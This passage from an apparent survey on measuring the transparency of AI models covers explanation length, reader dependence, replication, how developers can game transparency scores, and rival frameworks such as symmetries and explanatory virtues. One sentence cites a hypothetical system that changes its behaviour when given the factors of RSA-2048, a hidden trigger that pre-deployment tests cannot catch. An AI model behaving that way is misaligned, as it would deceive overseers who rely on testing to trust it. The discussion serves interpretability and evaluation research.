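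The results also apply to explanations in particular languages, such as lists of features and sets of units. A network trained on parity might have no small circuit but still have a one-sentence explanation in English. It is hard to check a sufficient reason for a network exactly, but it is not hard to check an explanation to within a tolerance. If readers are wrong about 5 per cent of the time, roughly 1,800 independent predictions are enough to estimate their error rate to within a percentage point, however large the network is.

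Filan anticipated part of this in 2020, when he listed as a criticism of his own approach that some of the information people need about a network might be impossible to extract in polynomial time. The hardness results show that this is a real danger for the smallest circuits, but they don't show that it applies to every useful explanation.

Lower limits on the length of an explanation can sometimes be proved if it must be written in a restricted language, but nothing comparable exists for explanations in English. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) asks how much of an image one must see to know what a certain digit classifier will answer. The image has 16 blocks, each with one of four values. Eleven blocks are enough for the 510 distinct test images, but 15 are necessary for all 4.3 billion possible images. A pair of images that differ only in one block and get different answers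 proves that the block is necessary. Simas could check all the possible images without listing them because the classifier is a decision tree, whose branches sort them into groups with the same answer.

### Repeating the test with other readers

A second group of loan officers should get about the same score as the first, but there is little evidence on whether such scores repeat. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated their result about apartment formulas with 750 new people, but Lage and colleagues found a significant effect of extra lines in only one of their two settings. Results can also depend on who analyses the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a case in which several research groups studied the same brain scans to answer the same question and got different results.

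Readers with different backgrounds may disagree about how transparent a model is. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that computes a noisy version of parity for two inputs. A student who can think only in weighted sums can't reproduce it, because no weighted sum gives that pattern. A researcher who also knows nonlinear functions can, so in the paper's framework the model is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student. By the formula for transparency, the student just needs a longer explanation, perhaps a table with four rows. Under both approaches the result depends on the reader, so a transparency score means very little without a description of the readers.

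### Gaming the score

A developer can improve a score without changing the model or the explanation, most easily by choosing which questions to ask. For example, 11 and 15 are both correct counts of the blocks Simas's classifier needs, depending on which images are included.

Rare cases are easy to hide, as with the patched system's four exceptions. If the bank's model treats 1 per cent of applicants in the opposite way to what its explanation implies, two out of three readers won't see such a case among 40 random applications. The developer could also leave these applicants out as untypical.

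Padding the test with easy questions also raises accuracy, but it shrinks the gain from the explanation. If the auditor's 40 questions came with 40 more that anybody could answer, accuracy with the explanation would rise from 88 to 94 per cent and accuracy without it from 64 to 82, so the gain would fall from 24 points to 12. A developer who wants a large gain would instead pick questions that mislead people who haven't read the explanation. Reporting accuracy both with and without the explanation makes each trick easier to spot.

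A developer who knows the questions in advance can list the answers. Both sides should therefore agree on a source of questions, and the developer should commit to an explanation before someone else draws questions from that source. The auditor should report a separate score for each group of cases that matters. After many of their findings failed to replicate, psychologists adopted a similar practice of publishing their plans before collecting data.

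### Facts available before a system runs

Filan's 2020 post sets a stricter standard for the terms people use to judge whether an AI system is dangerous. He wants structural definitions, which refer to facts that are easy to obtain before the system runs. He rejects subjective definitions, which refer to an observer's beliefs or preferences, because they are hard to measure. He also rejects performance-based definitions, which refer to what the system does once it runs, because by then it may already be doing harm.

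Filan asks this of terms such as agency, so applying it to transparency is an inference. But he rejects a quite similar definition, which counts a system as an agent if people can't usefully predict it mechanically but can predict it by assuming that it pursues some goal nearly as well as possible. He considers this definition both subjective and performance-based. The definition of transparency also depends on what helps a person predict a system. That person's predictions are beliefs, and checking them requires the system's answers.

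Filan's example of temperature suggests a reply. Physicists can define temperature by how a system's energy changes with its entropy, which Filan considers subjective, or as the reading on a thermometer. For a rational observer, the two definitions agree for almost every system. Filan therefore accepts a subjective definition if it depends only on beliefs and one can work out which beliefs a rational being should hold in given circumstances. Transparency could perhaps be defined using a similar standard reader, who has a stated body of knowledge and a limited number of steps, and who draws whatever conclusions the explanation supports. One could then calculate what this reader would predict.

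Nobody has shown that any count of bits, edges or operations tracks how much explanation people need, so transparency has no validated measure. Real readers also do much worse than the standard reader, who would have used the eight-feature formula to predict every apartment price exactly. A score based on the standard reader might satisfy Filan but be a poor guide to what loan officers can do.

Developers can measure how well readers predict a system by running it in a laboratory before anyone relies on it and comparing its answers with the readers' predictions. This works for loan applications, but not for the cases that worried Filan most, such as a system that changes its behaviour when given the factors of RSA-2048, because nobody can stage those cases in advance. To check predictions about them, someone would have to deduce the right answers from the system's parameters.

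### Symmetries as a rival standard

Barbiero and colleagues also want a definition that people can check and design for, but they call the ability to predict a model's outputs "essential (but not enough)". They require four symmetries, meaning things that must stay the same under some change or translation:

- Inference equivariance: the user can correctly predict the model's outputs.
- Information invariance: the model keeps only the information in its input that the task needs.
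- Concept-closure invariance: the model's variables mean the same as the user's words, so that "red" in the model is what the user calls red.
- Structural invariance: the model belongs to a family of functions that the user can reason about, such as weighted sums.

Barbiero and colleagues give two main reasons for going beyond prediction. Nobody can check a user's predictions on every possible input, and a user who predicts the outputs may still not understand how the model works internally. The transparency formula handles both problems because its question set can be a sample and can include questions about the model's internals. The other three symmetries then look like ways of making a model predictable rather than separate goals. Barbiero and colleagues partly support this reading, since they conclude that users can predict a model whose structure fits the way those users think.

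Their standard comes closer to Filan's. A developer can often tell from a model's design, before running it, whether it is a weighted sum of named concepts. But the framework takes as given the user's way of thinking, which is the hard part to measure.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that Barbiero and colleagues don't spell out how breaking a symmetry makes an interpretability method fail in practice. It also objects that researchers who look only for structure that people find natural may miss other structure that affects what the model does. Gauderis and colleagues add that the symmetries suit models designed to have them but aren't guaranteed in an ordinary trained network. They prefer to minimise description length, which puts every model on a scale. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), which also relies on symmetries, makes bounded reasoning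 one of its three requirements, which is something like the time limit.

### Explanatory virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as one of many virtues of an explanation, and take the others from several traditions in the philosophy of science. They say a good explanation also fits the data it was built on, predicts new data (which they call fruitfulness), makes definite predictions, connects separate observations, is consistent and appeals to general laws. Simplicity can be measured by the number of things an explanation assumes, its length in bits, or the length of the shortest program that could generate it, and these measures can rank the same two explanations differently. The definition of transparency uses only length and something close to fruitfulness.

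Another virtue on the list is being hard to vary. An explanation E has it if no small edit would increase

$$\log(\mathrm{Acc}(E))-k(E)$$

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the data and k(E) is its complexity. If both terms are in bits, this is the two-part sum from MDL with its sign reversed. A hard-to-vary explanation is therefore one that nobody can improve, by that measure, with a small change.

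The virtues are for choosing between explanations of one system, and are supposed to indicate which is more likely to be true. Transparency is for comparing systems, and even a false explanation counts if it lets readers predict the outputs, as the flipping story about the parity network does. But both standards reject some short descriptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a zip file is shorter than the original data but doesn't obviously give anyone more understanding. The definition of transparency rules out the zip file because no reader could predict anything from it.

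Most of the virtues on the list have formulas, but accuracy often conflicts with simplicity, and there is no set way to weigh one virtue against another. This limits the list's use as a measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate four methods by their own judgement, and find compact proofs promising because they take account of many of the virtues. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* objects that the virtues don't always single out one explanation, since a network can have many incompatible circuits that are all faithful and minimal. The list is a good guide to whether to believe an explanation, but it can't replace a test of what readers predict.

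### Which blanks each measure fills

A dash in the table means that the measure leaves that item unspecified. Tolerance is often unspecified because researchers report the error and let others decide whether it is small enough. The apartment-price experiments come closest to a complete claim because they varied the length of the explanation and tested people. If someone only counts edges or bits and concludes that people can understand the network, they are making a claim about something they didn't measure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this mismatch as a separate failure.

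| Measure | Length | Reader | Time limit | Question set | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation by decision trees, Wu, Hughes and colleagues | Questions per path | — | — | Test cases | — |
| Apartment-price formulas, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Two or eight features | 1,250 people in the first experiment | — | New apartments | — |
| Prediction tests, Hase and Bansal | — | Students with some computing or statistics | — | New and altered inputs | — |
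| Language models as readers, Mayne and colleagues | — | Five language models | — | 7,000 pairs of questions | — |
| Epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues | Bits of program | A computer | Number of steps | The data | — |
| Sparse autoencoder code, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey | Bits per token | — | — | The network's activity on a dataset | Agreed error in the activity |
| Circuit size, Gao and colleagues | Edges | — | — | 20 coding tasks | Set level of task performance |
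| Compositional description length, Gauderis and colleagues | Bits | Included as a cost, but not measured | — | Chosen by the user | Chosen by the user |
| Compact proofs, Gross and colleagues | Operations in the proof | A computer | — | All inputs | — |
| Surprise accounting, ARC | Bits of surprise | — | — | All inputs | — |
| Four symmetries, Barbiero and colleagues | — | A user whose way of thinking is given | — | All inputs | Zero |
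| Explanatory virtues, *Evaluating Explanations* | Three rival measures | — | — | Past and future data | — |
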